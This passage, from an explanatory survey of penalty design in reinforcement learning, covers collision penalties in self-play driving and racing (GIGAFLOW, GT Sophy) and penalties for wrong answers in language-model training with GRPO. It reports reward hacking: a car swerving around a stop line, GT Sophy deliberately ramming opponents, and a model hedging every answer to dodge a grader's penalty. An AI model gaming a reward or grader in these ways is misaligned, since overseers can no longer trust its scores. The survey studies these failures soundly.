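The filter treats positive and negative advantages alike, so it doesn't make the policy risk-averse. But a larger collision penalty would probably increase the largest advantages and therefore the threshold, so the filter would discard more of the small advantages from which the policy learns to keep its lane and drive comfortably.

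### How safely GIGAFLOW's policy drove

The finished policy beat the best specialised policies on three driving benchmarks. One of them, Waymax, starts from scenes that Waymo recorded on real roads and fills them with rule-based traffic. The policy collided in 187 of 44,097 scenes, or 0.43%. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues examined every collision and judged that only five were both avoidable and the policy's fault.

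The policy drove an average of 3 million km between incidents in traffic made up of copies of itself. The penalties only partly explain this result. For this test, the researchers set the collision and off-road weights to their maximum of 3, but they also had the policy make 15 decisions a second instead of about three and added 10 cm to each side of the vehicles it perceived. Every other driver also followed the same cautious policy, which does not happen on real roads.

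### What emerged and what broke in Tartu

Researchers at the University of Tartu tried a similar approach on a map of their city, where they hope to deploy the result. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, a car receives a reward of 0.25 for each waypoint and a penalty of C(1 + 0.1v) for hitting another vehicle, where C is between 0 and 1 and v is speed in m/s. At 15 m/s, the largest penalty is 2.5, equal to the reward for ten waypoints. A car has at most eight waypoints, so this penalty exceeds the reward for its whole route. Unlike in GIGAFLOW, C also multiplies the speed term, so a car with C = 0 receives no penalty for hitting another vehicle at any speed.

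The policy responded to these weights. At least one car with C below 0.1 was involved in 49% of collisions, although only about a fifth of random pairs of cars would include one. Cars with a very low weight for leaving the road did so more often, but above 0.25 a higher weight made no further difference.

Some traffic rules emerged without any reward for following them. In 127 of 128 scenes where a car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it changed lanes before turning. In 63 scenes where two cars would have met at a junction or roundabout, they never collided. However, the car on the main road gave way in 59% of these scenes, even when the side road had the stop line. Removing the stop lines from the policy's input changed which car gave way in only one scene. The reward contained no penalty for crossing those lines, so it did not directly train the policy to obey them.

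The red-light penalty failed differently. The researchers inspected 110 violations in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. They estimated that 84% came from a mismatch between CARLA's definition of a violation and the one used in training, and that in the other 16% the car had exploited the reward. The stop line covered only the lane entering the junction, so the car avoided the penalty by swerving into the oncoming lane and driving around the line. A higher penalty weight would only have made this detour more attractive. The researchers suggest also penalising cars for driving through the junction while the light is red.

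On Waymax, the better of the two Tartu policies collided in 2.2% of scenes, about five times GIGAFLOW's rate. The Tartu policy had a network roughly a tenth the size of GIGAFLOW's and 57 years of simulated driving instead of 9,500, so the reward may explain little of this gap.

### More penalties and unfamiliar traffic

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more detailed reward produces safer driving. They trained one policy on a simple reward and another on a complex one, each by self-play for 100 billion steps with fixed reward weights. The simple reward covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road, and the last two each had a weight of 0.5. The complex reward raised both weights to 3 and added most of GIGAFLOW's other terms, such as comfort and lane keeping.

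Both policies were tested on 1,000 busy scenes from Waymo's recordings. With the simple reward, the rate of collisions that the policy caused was close to zero in the self-play traffic used in training. In traffic that followed a standard rule-based model, the rate was about ten times as high, and further training did not steadily reduce it. With the complex reward, the gap was even wider. The two rewards differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the collision weight, but a weight six times as large evidently did not prepare the policy for unfamiliar drivers.

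The team also trained a policy with random weights and tested three driving styles in rule-based traffic. The aggressive style, with a collision weight of 0.2, collided most often. The normal and cautious styles both had a collision weight of 3, but the cautious one collided slightly more, which Distelzweig and colleagues attribute to hesitation in dense traffic. The cautious style's comfort penalty was also twice as large, which may have discouraged necessary hard braking.

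They consider random weights an effective way to handle unfamiliar traffic, but point out that GIGAFLOW needed an enormous amount of training. The designer also has to search for good ranges for the weights.

### Adding human driving

Human driving data can also teach a car what a simple penalty leaves out. Waymo researchers took this approach in *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2022). Their algorithm, BC-SAC, adds an imitation term to SAC's policy update, while the critic learns from a reward that covers only collisions and leaving the road. That reward alone wouldn't encourage the car to move, but the imitation term does. In situations that the human data don't cover, the reward guides the policy instead.

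The researchers trained the policy on more than 100,000 miles of urban driving. In the most difficult test scenes, it had over 38% fewer safety events than policies trained by imitation alone. Imitation alone already worked well in easy scenes.

Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, trained a driving policy mainly through 20 billion steps of self-play. The policy received +1 for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They had first trained a small model to imitate human drivers. During self-play, an extra term in the training loss penalised the policy when its action probabilities were very different from that model's.

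The table shows results from 10,000 new scenes in which the other road users followed their recorded paths.

| Human driving used | Collisions the car caused | Left the road | Reached the goal without a collision or leaving the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 97.6% |

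Thirty minutes of human driving cut the collisions the car caused by two-thirds. The car also left the road more often, so its overall success rate hardly changed. The recorded road users could not react to the car, so this is an imperfect test of how well it would drive among real drivers.

Human data also made the remaining collisions milder. The share of collisions with a change of speed above 15 mph (24 km/h) fell from 23.3% to 2.0%, even though the reward was −1 for any collision, regardless of speed. This is probably because the policy drove more slowly, averaging 64 steps per episode instead of 38. GIGAFLOW's speed term is meant to have the same effect.

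*CorrectionPlanner* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) also starts with imitation and then uses a simple reward. A drive without a collision earns up to 1, depending on how far the car gets compared with the human driver, and a drive with a collision earns −1. A separate network predicts whether each planned movement will soon lead to a collision, and if so, the planner proposes a different one. On Waymax, its collision rate was over 20% lower than those of other learned planners, though this reflects the checking step as well as the penalty.

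### Removing the collision penalty

Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DriveVLM-RL*, tested whether a car could learn to avoid collisions without being penalised for them. Their reward relies on models that connect images with language. One compares an overhead view of the road with two sentences, one about a clear road and one about a crash. When a detector finds a pedestrian or cyclist, a larger model also describes the danger. The more dangerous the scene appears, the lower the speed that earns the most reward. The car needs these models only during training.

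The standard version adds a large penalty for any collision. In their CARLA test, Huang and colleagues set this penalty to zero. Hitting another vehicle still ended the episode, so the car lost its future reward, but hitting a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist had no direct consequence.

They compared the method with their earlier method, VLM-RL, which uses only fixed sentences, and with ChatScene-PPO, which rewards smooth driving. The table shows the results at the end of training without the penalty.

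| Method | Episodes with a vehicle collision | Episodes with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist collision | Distance per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatScene-PPO | 81.3% | 32.7% | 1,390 m |
| VLM-RL | 17.0% | 33.7% | 1,024 m |
| DriveVLM-RL | 23.0% | 27.3% | 865 m |

DriveVLM-RL had the fewest episodes with a collision involving a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist, but it also drove the shortest distance. Per kilometre, it had about 0.32 such episodes, compared with 0.33 for VLM-RL and 0.24 for ChatScene-PPO. The comparison is rough because an episode with several collisions counts only once, but it weakens the case that the language models protected people better. DriveVLM-RL was also far from safe, since it hit someone in more than a quarter of its episodes.

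Removing the penalty lowered DriveVLM-RL's success rate from 57% to 50%, a difference of two drives out of 30 (three trained policies on 10 test routes each). The average number of collisions per drive was 0.2 with or without the penalty. The loss of future reward after a collision probably gave the policies some incentive to avoid hitting vehicles even without the penalty, as it did for the race car that Sivashangaran and colleagues trained without a collision penalty.

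### How much risk these rewards accept

The break-even rule gives a rough comparison of the penalties. The next table is based only on the reward for one goal and the penalty for a collision at 15 m/s, with standing still assumed to earn nothing.

| Reward | One goal | Collision penalty | Crash probability per goal at which driving breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, highest weight | 1 | 4.5 | 18% |
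| *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, highest weight | 0.25 | 2.5 | 9% |
| Distelzweig and colleagues, simple reward | 1 | 2 | 33% |
| Cornelisse and colleagues, with human data | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Guo and colleagues, full progress | 1 | 1 | 50% |

Under all five rewards, a car would accept far more risk than any human driver if the only alternative were to stay parked, much as it would under the older rewards that Knox and colleagues audited. As in GPUDrive, the trained cars crash much less often than these figures suggest, because braking or steering usually loses them little reward. The small penalties become a concern when the only safe choice loses a lot of reward, such as waiting for several minutes.

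### Constraints and real cars

A constraint would let the designer set the acceptable risk directly. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (Fischer, Steiner and colleagues, 2023) trains a highway driving policy with a version of PPO-Lagrangian that learns a separate multiplier for each state. The cost depends on the distance to other vehicles and how quickly the car is approaching them, so the policy can learn from dangerous situations that don't end in a crash. A conventional planner then starts its calculations from the policy's path. In a highway scenario, the combination was safer and performed better than either part alone.

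That experiment used a simplified model of a car's motion, and Greenberg and colleagues tested conditional value at risk (CVaR) in a driving game. Neither result shows how well a learned multiplier or a CVaR objective would work on a real car.

On a real car, any of these policies would also have to work from camera images instead of the exact positions that a simulator provides. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* makes this change in stages. A teacher policy first learns from exact positions and random reward weights, as in GIGAFLOW. A camera-based student then learns to copy the teacher's planned paths, and further training adapts its vision to real images. The student never receives a collision penalty, so it learns caution only by copying the teacher. In a photorealistic simulator, the student scored 38.5, compared with 35.7 for the same network trained on human driving.

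Apple, Waymo and XPENG, a Chinese carmaker whose researchers co-wrote *CorrectionPlanner*, have all contributed to published research on driving rewards. But these publications describe experiments, and none gives the reward used for a car in commercial service. Waymo's summary of BC-SAC names its two penalties without stating their sizes. Outsiders therefore can't use these publications to work out how much crash risk a commercial system's reward would allow, or whether that system was trained with a collision penalty at all.

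## Penalties and distributional critics in games

A game usually has its own score, so the designer doesn't have to invent a reward. The designer still has to decide whether to use the score unchanged and how to discourage play that scores well but breaks the rules.

### Wins, losses and clipped scores

In board games the usual reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, given only at the end of the game. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2020) traces the methods behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. Its successor AlphaZero learned entirely by self-play, where each decisive game gives one side +1 and the other −1. Wins and losses are therefore equally frequent however strong the program becomes.

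In a game without draws, where a win gives a reward of 1 and a loss gives −1, a critic's prediction of 0.6 corresponds to an 80% chance of winning. A win is then 0.4 better than predicted, and a loss is 1.6 worse. The margin of victory doesn't affect the reward, so a program that is ahead will choose a near-certain win by half a point over a riskier win by 20. This looks cautious, but the program is only maximising its average reward.

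Atari games have scores on very different scales. To train DQN on dozens of games with the same settings, *Human-Level Control Through Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih et al., 2015) clipped every reward to between −1 and 1. The paper acknowledges that the agent could then no longer tell large rewards from small ones. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, a pellet worth 10 points and a ghost worth up to 1,600 both give a reward of 1. Losses are clipped in the same way, so −1 and −1,000 both become −1.

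Later agents compress large numbers instead of cutting them off. DreamerV3, which Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the function

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1)

| Reward | Clipped | Symlog |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | −1 | −0.69 |
| −10 | −1 | −2.40 |
| −100 | −1 | −4.62 |
| −1,000 | −1 | −6.91 |

Compression keeps the order of outcomes but can still hide a disaster if the agent averages the compressed values. Suppose an action gives +1 with 99% probability and −1,000 otherwise. Its true average is −9.01. Clipping changes this to +0.98, and averaging the symlog values and converting back gives +0.85, so both methods make the action look good.

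The later version of DreamerV3 avoids this by using the function only to space the critic's 255 bins, which are about 0.17 apart near zero and about 160 apart near −1,000. The critic learns a probability for each bin and averages the bins' original values, weighted by those probabilities, so accurate probabilities would give about −9 in this example. C51's evenly spaced bins can't cover such a range without becoming coarse everywhere.

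DreamerV3 divides returns by the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles when that gap is larger than 1. Extreme values outside those percentiles don't affect the scale, so a rare, large negative return stays large relative to ordinary returns. For example, if the percentiles are 0 and 50, a return of −1,000 becomes −20, while returns between the percentiles differ by at most 1 after scaling.

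### The rewards of OpenAI Five

A match of Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes, lasts around 45 minutes, so a reward only at the end would teach very slowly. OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions in 2019, therefore learned from many smaller rewards as well. Berner and colleagues (2019) published them in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*. These are some of the main ones:

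| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| Destroying an enemy barracks | +6 |
| Winning the match | +5 |
| Destroying an enemy tower | +2.25 to +4.5 |
| Gaining one unit of gold | +0.006 |
| Gaining one point of experience | +0.002 |
| Spending a second in the wrong lane | −0.15 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 |
| Dying | −1 |
| Losing the team's courier | −2 |

The largest penalty in the table is a third the size of the largest reward, and the penalty for a death is only a fifth of the reward for a win. But the system also subtracts the other team's average reward from each hero's own. Losing the match therefore lowers a hero's reward by 5, and losing a barracks lowers it by 6, although the table lists neither as a penalty.

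Killing an enemy also brings gold and experience, so the designers gave the kill itself a reward of −0.6 to keep the total from becoming too large, not to discourage killing. All rewards except the one for winning shrink by 40% every ten minutes. After half an hour, a barracks is worth 1.3 and a death −0.22, while a win is still worth 5.

### Gran Turismo Sophy and QR-SAC

Gran Turismo Sophy (GT Sophy) is a racing agent that Sony AI developed for the PlayStation series Gran Turismo. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes its training. According to Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026), the agent has been a permanent feature of Gran Turismo 7 since November 2023.

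Its learning algorithm, quantile regression soft actor-critic (QR-SAC), changes SAC in two ways. The critic predicts 32 quantiles of the return instead of only the mean, and it learns from several steps of actual rewards before relying on its own prediction. QR-SAC trains two critics and takes its targets from the one with the lower mean.

The policy uses only the lower of the two means, plus SAC's entropy bonus, so any caution about collisions has to come from the reward, not the quantiles. Wurman and colleagues found that the quantiles did help with speed, and that without them the agent would not have beaten the best human lap time on the Lago Maggiore track.

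### Why the weights need their units

GT Sophy's main reward is its progress along the centre line of the track, in metres. Penalties apply for leaving the track, hitting walls and touching other cars. *Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (Kompella, Walsh and colleagues, 2022) lists the weights for Sarthe, the Le Mans circuit, and reuses them in an overtaking exercise. The last column below gives the reward for one step of 0.1 seconds at 200 km/h, assuming that the formulas use seconds for time and metres per second for the speed difference between cars.

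| Term | What the weight multiplies | Weight | Example | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | Metres along the track | 1 | Normal driving | +5.6 |
| Passing | Metres gained on a nearby car | 0.5 | Gaining 1 metre | +0.5 |
| Off course | Time off course × speed in km/h | 5 | Off course for the whole step | −100 |
| Wall | Time in contact × speed in km/h squared | 0.1 | Touching for the whole step | −400 |
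| Any car contact | 1 if the cars touch | 4 | Contact | −4 |
| Rear contact | Square of the speed difference | 0.1 | 5 m/s faster than the car ahead | −2.5 |
| Unsportsmanlike contact | 1 if the contact meets the definition | 5 | Contact | −5 |

Leaving the course and unsportsmanlike contact both have a weight of 5, but in this example the penalty for leaving the course is 20 times as large. The wall term has one of the smallest weights but by far the largest penalty. At Lago Maggiore the off-course weight is only 0.01, 500 times smaller than at Sarthe, but the formula for that track squares the speed. At 200 km/h the penalty is therefore 40 per step, only 2.5 times smaller than at Sarthe.

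Penalties based on squared speed were sometimes large enough to make the critic's training unstable, so Wurman and colleagues limited the size of each update to the critic. Clipping the rewards instead, as DQN does, would have given a scrape along a wall and a high-speed crash the same penalty. Limiting the updates preserves the difference in reward, although the critic may need more updates to learn it.

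The off-course penalty also made the car faster. The car already earned no progress reward while off course, but cutting a corner could still put it further ahead when it returned. In time trials at Lago Maggiore, removing the penalty reduced the share of laps within the track limits from 98% to 90% and made the average lap about 0.6 seconds slower.

With the progress reward alone, the agent learned to follow a fast opponent, because this earned plenty of reward without risking a collision. The passing reward encouraged it to overtake. It adds reward for each metre gained on any car from 40 metres ahead to 20 metres behind, and subtracts the same amount for each metre lost. The agent therefore can't collect reward by repeatedly overtaking a car and dropping back, unlike the bicycle agent, which collected reward by riding in circles.

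### Between ramming and timidity

Racing stewards tolerate some accidental contact but punish drivers who cause a collision through poor conduct. The rules are vague, and stewards consider the context, including what happened to the other car afterwards. GT Sophy received only a signal from the game that two cars had touched.

Ramming can be worthwhile when the penalty for contact is small. With the Sarthe weights, overtaking a car from 40 metres behind to 20 metres ahead earns a passing reward of 30 before discounting. One step of unsportsmanlike contact incurs a penalty of 9, plus the penalty for any difference in speed. If pushing is the only way past, the agent gains more than it loses. It may lose little else, because the other car is often the one that spins off the track.

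Wurman and colleagues first tried to penalise the agent according to how much it was to blame. As they modelled blame more accurately, stewards and test drivers judged the resulting policies much too aggressive. According to Sony AI, internal tests a week before the first public race in July 2021 showed that GT Sophy was deliberately crashing into opponents and blocking them aggressively. The team changed the reward and trained new agents within that week.

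For the final races, the team penalised every collision regardless of fault and added further penalties for contact that stewards would probably punish. One of these, for hitting a car from behind, grows with the square of the speed difference. Raising the penalty for any contact had made the agent drive very timidly at Sarthe, where the cars are fast and collisions are hard to avoid, so the team added an unsportsmanlike-contact penalty for that track. It applies if the agent hits a car from behind or from the side on a straight, or is in a collision on a bend, unless the other car ran into it from behind.

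This rule only approximates a steward's judgement. On a bend, for example, it can penalise an agent that an opponent swerved into. But penalising some blameless contact gives the agent a reason to leave room for other drivers' mistakes. A human may brake slightly earlier for a corner than GT Sophy would, and stewards would blame GT Sophy for hitting the car from behind.

When the team removed parts of the collision penalty in later tests, GT Sophy became notably more aggressive. The same reward can also produce different driving behavior depending on the opponents used in training. Agents that trained only against the game's built-in drivers were too aggressive, while those that trained against an aggressive opponent became less competitive.

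To choose which policy would race, a committee compared saved policies on speed and collisions instead of relying on the reward alone, and then had test drivers race against the finalists. Because the start at Sarthe was crowded, the team used one policy for the first 2,100 metres and a slightly more competitive one afterwards.

GT Sophy lost the July team event to four leading human players by 86 points to 70, but won the October rematch by 104 to 52. In the last race of the rematch, however, its four cars received two penalties for excessive contact, while the human team received one penalty and two warnings.

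### Remembering rare penalties

As an agent improves, it makes fewer mistakes and receives fewer penalties. Algorithms such as QR-SAC learn from a replay buffer of recent experience, so new driving data gradually replaces the old crashes. The critic may then become less accurate at predicting the penalties for crashing.

Kompella and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a grid world with a 1-point penalty for each spike the agent hit. With ordinary storage, the agents learned to reach the goal and avoid the spikes, but many later failed when they started a few squares closer to the spikes, even though they had succeeded from there earlier in training. The researchers then kept the steps leading up to each contact with a spike in a separate table and drew a fixed share of every training batch from it. Agents trained this way kept improving. The method also reduced off-course driving in Gran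 Turismo.

GT Sophy's designers used a related method at Sarthe. Whenever the agent lost control in a test, they saved the state from just before the mistake and used it as a starting point for more training. Both methods ensure that the learner keeps encountering a penalty, without changing the penalty's size.

### Racing from a camera image

The original GT Sophy receives the exact position and speed of nearby cars, which a real car would have to estimate. Vasco, Seno and colleagues (2024), in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo*, trained a policy that uses only a small camera image and measurements from the car itself. The policy drove alone, so its penalties covered leaving the track, hitting walls and abrupt steering. On each of three tracks, it beat the fastest of more than 130,000 human players.

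*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to races against other cars. The policy has a memory to keep track of cars that are no longer in view. As before, the critic receives exact positions only during training and predicts 32 quantiles.

Each step of contact brings a penalty of 6 plus half the square of the speed difference, and each metre gained on a nearby car adds a reward of 3. Overtaking a car across the full 60 metres therefore earns 180, which equals the fixed penalty for 30 steps of contact. With the older Sarthe weights, the same overtake earns as much as seven or eight steps of the penalty for any contact would deduct.

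The agent started last in a field of 20 and raced four laps against the game's built-in drivers. Lee and colleagues compared the agent with a human champion and with a version of GT Sophy that had trained against the same drivers.

| Track | Winning margin | Contact with other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Tokyo Expressway | Larger than GT Sophy's and the champion's | No problem reported |
| Spa | Similar to GT Sophy's, larger than the champion's | No problem reported |
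| Sarthe | Larger than in most of the champion's races | More than for GT Sophy or the champion |

For the final test, the researchers chose the saved policy with the largest winning margin among those with less contact than the champion had in their worst race. This works like a constraint on the choice of policy rather than on training. The limit was lenient because it came from the champion's worst race, not the average. At Sarthe, the chosen policy still spent more time in contact than the champion overall. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the randomness of the game, since most collisions happened at the first corner.

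### Letting a language model write the reward

*Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (Ma, Subramanian et al., 2025) used a language model to write the reward from a short instruction to win races, obey the rules and show good sportsmanship. In each of four rounds, the model wrote ten reward functions and the system trained agents on five of them. A second model compared the agents' driving and picked the best agent. A person then commented on that agent, and the first model revised the agent's reward function.

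The comparison agent was a recent version of GT Sophy with an eight-term reward. The reward includes a fixed penalty for any contact and another based on an estimate of fault, and it also discourages jerky steering. Ma and colleagues set limits on contact time and time off course, using the highest value of each from five training runs of GT Sophy. They counted any agent that exceeded either limit as finishing last.

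| Method | Runs within both limits | Runs with a better average finish than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Several rewards per round, with human comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One reward per round, with human comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Several rewards per round, with comments from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Human comments seem to have mattered most for conduct. Without them, seven of the ten runs produced an agent that touched other cars or left the track too often.

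The language model included penalties for collisions and track limits in all 200 reward functions that Ma and colleagues analysed from the first method. The functions differed mostly in their weights. The researchers took the rewards from two weaker runs and adjusted only the weights to match those of the best run as closely as possible. One of the retrained agents performed better. The other finished higher than before but collided more often, even though its adjusted reward was almost perfectly correlated with the best one.

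## Penalties for wrong answers in language-model training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains language models on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics problems. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a program marks each one, and training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. A right answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one either 0 or −1 (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, *F-GRPO*, 2026). The choice between 0 and −1 makes no difference with the most widely used training method.

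### Why 0, −1 and −100 are the same penalty

That method is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in 2024. It has no critic. Instead, it compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token (a word or part of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. Suppose the model writes eight answers, of which seven are right and score 1 each.

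| Reward for the wrong answer | Group mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of the wrong answer | Advantage of each right answer | Wrong answer without the division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.875 | 0.33 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −0.875 |
| −1 | 0.75 | 0.66 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −1.75 |
| −100 | −11.6 | 33.4 | −2.65 | +0.38 | −88.4 |

When only two rewards are possible, changing one of them just shifts and stretches the scale. Subtracting the mean removes the shift, and dividing by the standard deviation removes the stretch. (Code that calculates the standard deviation with n − 1 gives −2.47 and +0.35, but these figures don't depend on the penalty either.)

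The advantages depend only on the share p of right answers in the group. A right answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one gets −√(p/(1 − p)), so a wrong answer is penalized most on problems the model nearly always solves. With four right answers out of eight, the advantages are +1 and −1, and with one right answer they are +2.65 and −0.38.

If all eight answers are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the penalty has no effect, whatever its size. Plyusov and colleagues give the probability that a group contains both right and wrong answers, which for eight answers is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p is now the model's success rate on the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time learns from it in only about a third of groups.

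### Arguments over the division

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) proposed Dr. GRPO, a variant that leaves out the division by the standard deviation on the grounds that it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard prompts. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) calculates that, with the division, a small improvement in the success rate p has a weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)). This weight is 2 for a problem the model solves half the time and about 10 for one it solves 1% of the time, whereas Dr. GRPO weights both equally.

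*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, says GRPO's formula has its strongest effect on prompts where almost all the answers are right or almost all are wrong. This is true of the single odd answer, but the group as a whole has more influence when its answers are evenly split. The absolute values of the eight advantages add up to 5.3 when seven answers are right and 8 when four are. Without division by the standard deviation, and with rewards of 0 and 1, the totals are 1.75 and 4, so the division narrows the relative gap.

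*RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards amplifies noise when those rewards barely differ. The division also amplifies small penalties. If all eight answers in a group are right but one loses 0.01 for being slightly too long, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had been the only wrong one.

Dropping the division can also cause problems when the reward has several parts. *GDPO* (2026) trained a small Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for correctness and another for format. The model's outputs had the correct format 76% of the time with the division and never without it, although accuracy was almost the same.

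### Adding "I don't know"

The size of the penalty matters again once there is a third possible reward. Suppose a group of eight responses contains two right answers, which score 1, three wrong answers, which receive the penalty, and three abstentions, which score 0.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Advantage: right | Advantage: declines | Advantage: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
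| 1 | +1.44 | +0.16 | −1.12 |
| 9 | +0.90 | +0.68 | −1.29 |
| 100 | +0.79 | +0.77 | −1.29 |

With no penalty for wrong answers, declining to answer is as bad as being wrong. With a penalty of 1, declining becomes slightly more likely. Raising the penalty from 9 to 100 hardly changes the advantage of a wrong answer, but it nearly removes the difference between answering correctly and declining. A very large penalty therefore mostly weakens the incentive to find the right answer.

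Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a rule for choosing the penalty. It is the break-even rule for collisions, with declining in place of staying parked. To make answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t, the penalty L for a mistake must be

L = t/(1 − t)

Kalai and colleagues proposed the rule for tests, and suggested stating the penalty in the question so that the model can adjust to it. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% require penalties of 1, 3 and 9, though their 2025 paper misprints the penalty of 3 as 2.

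A later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested this on four leading models from late 2025, using 4,326 factual questions. With a stated penalty of 3 or 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. The instructions were clear, which suggests that the models overestimated their own accuracy. The paper also notes that a penalty of L for errors creates the same incentives as a reward of t for declining and 0 for errors. Under GRPO the two schemes are identical, because one is a shifted and rescaled version of the other.

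But GRPO's division can interfere with the threshold. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with two responses per group, the division keeps only the sign of the difference between their rewards. If one response answers and the other declines, a right answer gets +1 and a wrong one −1, whatever the penalty, so the model gains from answering whenever it is more than 50% confident.

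If seven responses in a group of eight decline and one answers, the answer's advantage is +2.65 if it is right and −2.65 if it is wrong, whatever the size of the penalty. With a penalty of 9, a model that is 70% confident should decline, because answering has an average score of −2. But the average advantage of answering in such a group is about +1.06, so training makes answering more likely. The size of the penalty matters in groups with more answers, so the model would probably end up answering such questions some of the time. Leaving out the division by the group's standard deviation restores the intended confidence threshold.

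*Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) found a related effect in models that learn to predict probabilities. The division pushed them towards overconfident predictions, while models trained without it were well calibrated.

### What three-valued rewards achieve

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained models with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, and compared this with a two-valued reward that gives −1 for declining as well. With the three-valued reward, answering has a higher expected reward than declining when the chance of being right is above 50%. Because the threshold is 50%, the division doesn't shift it in the cases above.

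The two-valued reward discourages refusals in any group that contains a right answer. In a group with only wrong answers and refusals, all the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that group. The three-valued reward gives refusals in such a group a positive advantage. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, when the model is given retrieved documents.

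| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% |
| Two-valued reward | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% |
| Three-valued reward | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |

Training with the three-valued reward led to half as many wrong answers as training with the two-valued one, and accuracy was less than four points lower. On hard questions that almost no method answered correctly, the model declined to answer 84.5% of the time.

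Accuracy fell more when the model had to rely on memory. Without retrieved documents, the share of questions that Qwen2.5 7B answered wrongly fell from 61.4% before training to 12.9% after, on average over four benchmarks, but its accuracy also fell, from 22.7% to 18.6%.

Wei and colleagues also varied the reward for declining while keeping the rewards for correct and wrong answers at +1 and −1. The last two columns show the same results scored with different penalties for errors.

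| Reward for declining | Confidence needed to answer | Right | Wrong | Score with a penalty of 1 | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 34.7 | +3.1 |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for declining. But their main measure, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, uses the same scoring as training with that reward. If a wrong answer counts three times as much as a right one, the model trained with +0.5 for declining scores higher, so the best reward depends on how harmful mistakes are in use.

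*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the reward for declining directly controls the trade-off between accuracy and wrong answers. Moderate values worked best, particularly in larger models. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) adjust the reward during training, using the model's other answers to the same question to gauge its confidence. This had a modest advantage over a fixed three-valued reward, beating it on 17 of 31 datasets without reducing accuracy.

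A model with too much incentive to decline refuses questions it could answer. This happened to one of Wei and colleagues' comparison models, although it learned from examples instead of rewards. In its training data, questions beyond its knowledge were relabelled with "I don't know". On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it declined 91.3% of the time and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% right without this training.

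Hedging is harder to detect. A three-valued reward has no separate score for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912", so the grader has to count it as an answer or a refusal. If the grader counts it as right when the guess is correct and as a refusal when it isn't, the model can avoid the penalty by hedging every answer. Designers need to fix this in the grading rule, because a larger penalty would only strengthen the incentive to hedge.

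### Learning only from mistakes

In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested what wrong answers contribute to training. The model wrote eight answers to each of 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. One version trained only on the wrong answers, each with a reward of −1, and another only on the right answers, each with a reward of +1. Both left out GRPO's normalisation, which would have turned a set of identical rewards into zeros, and the KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the starting model.

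Their measure, *Pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Pass@256 shows whether the model can still find a solution at all, so it falls if training narrows the range of methods the model tries. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as percentages:

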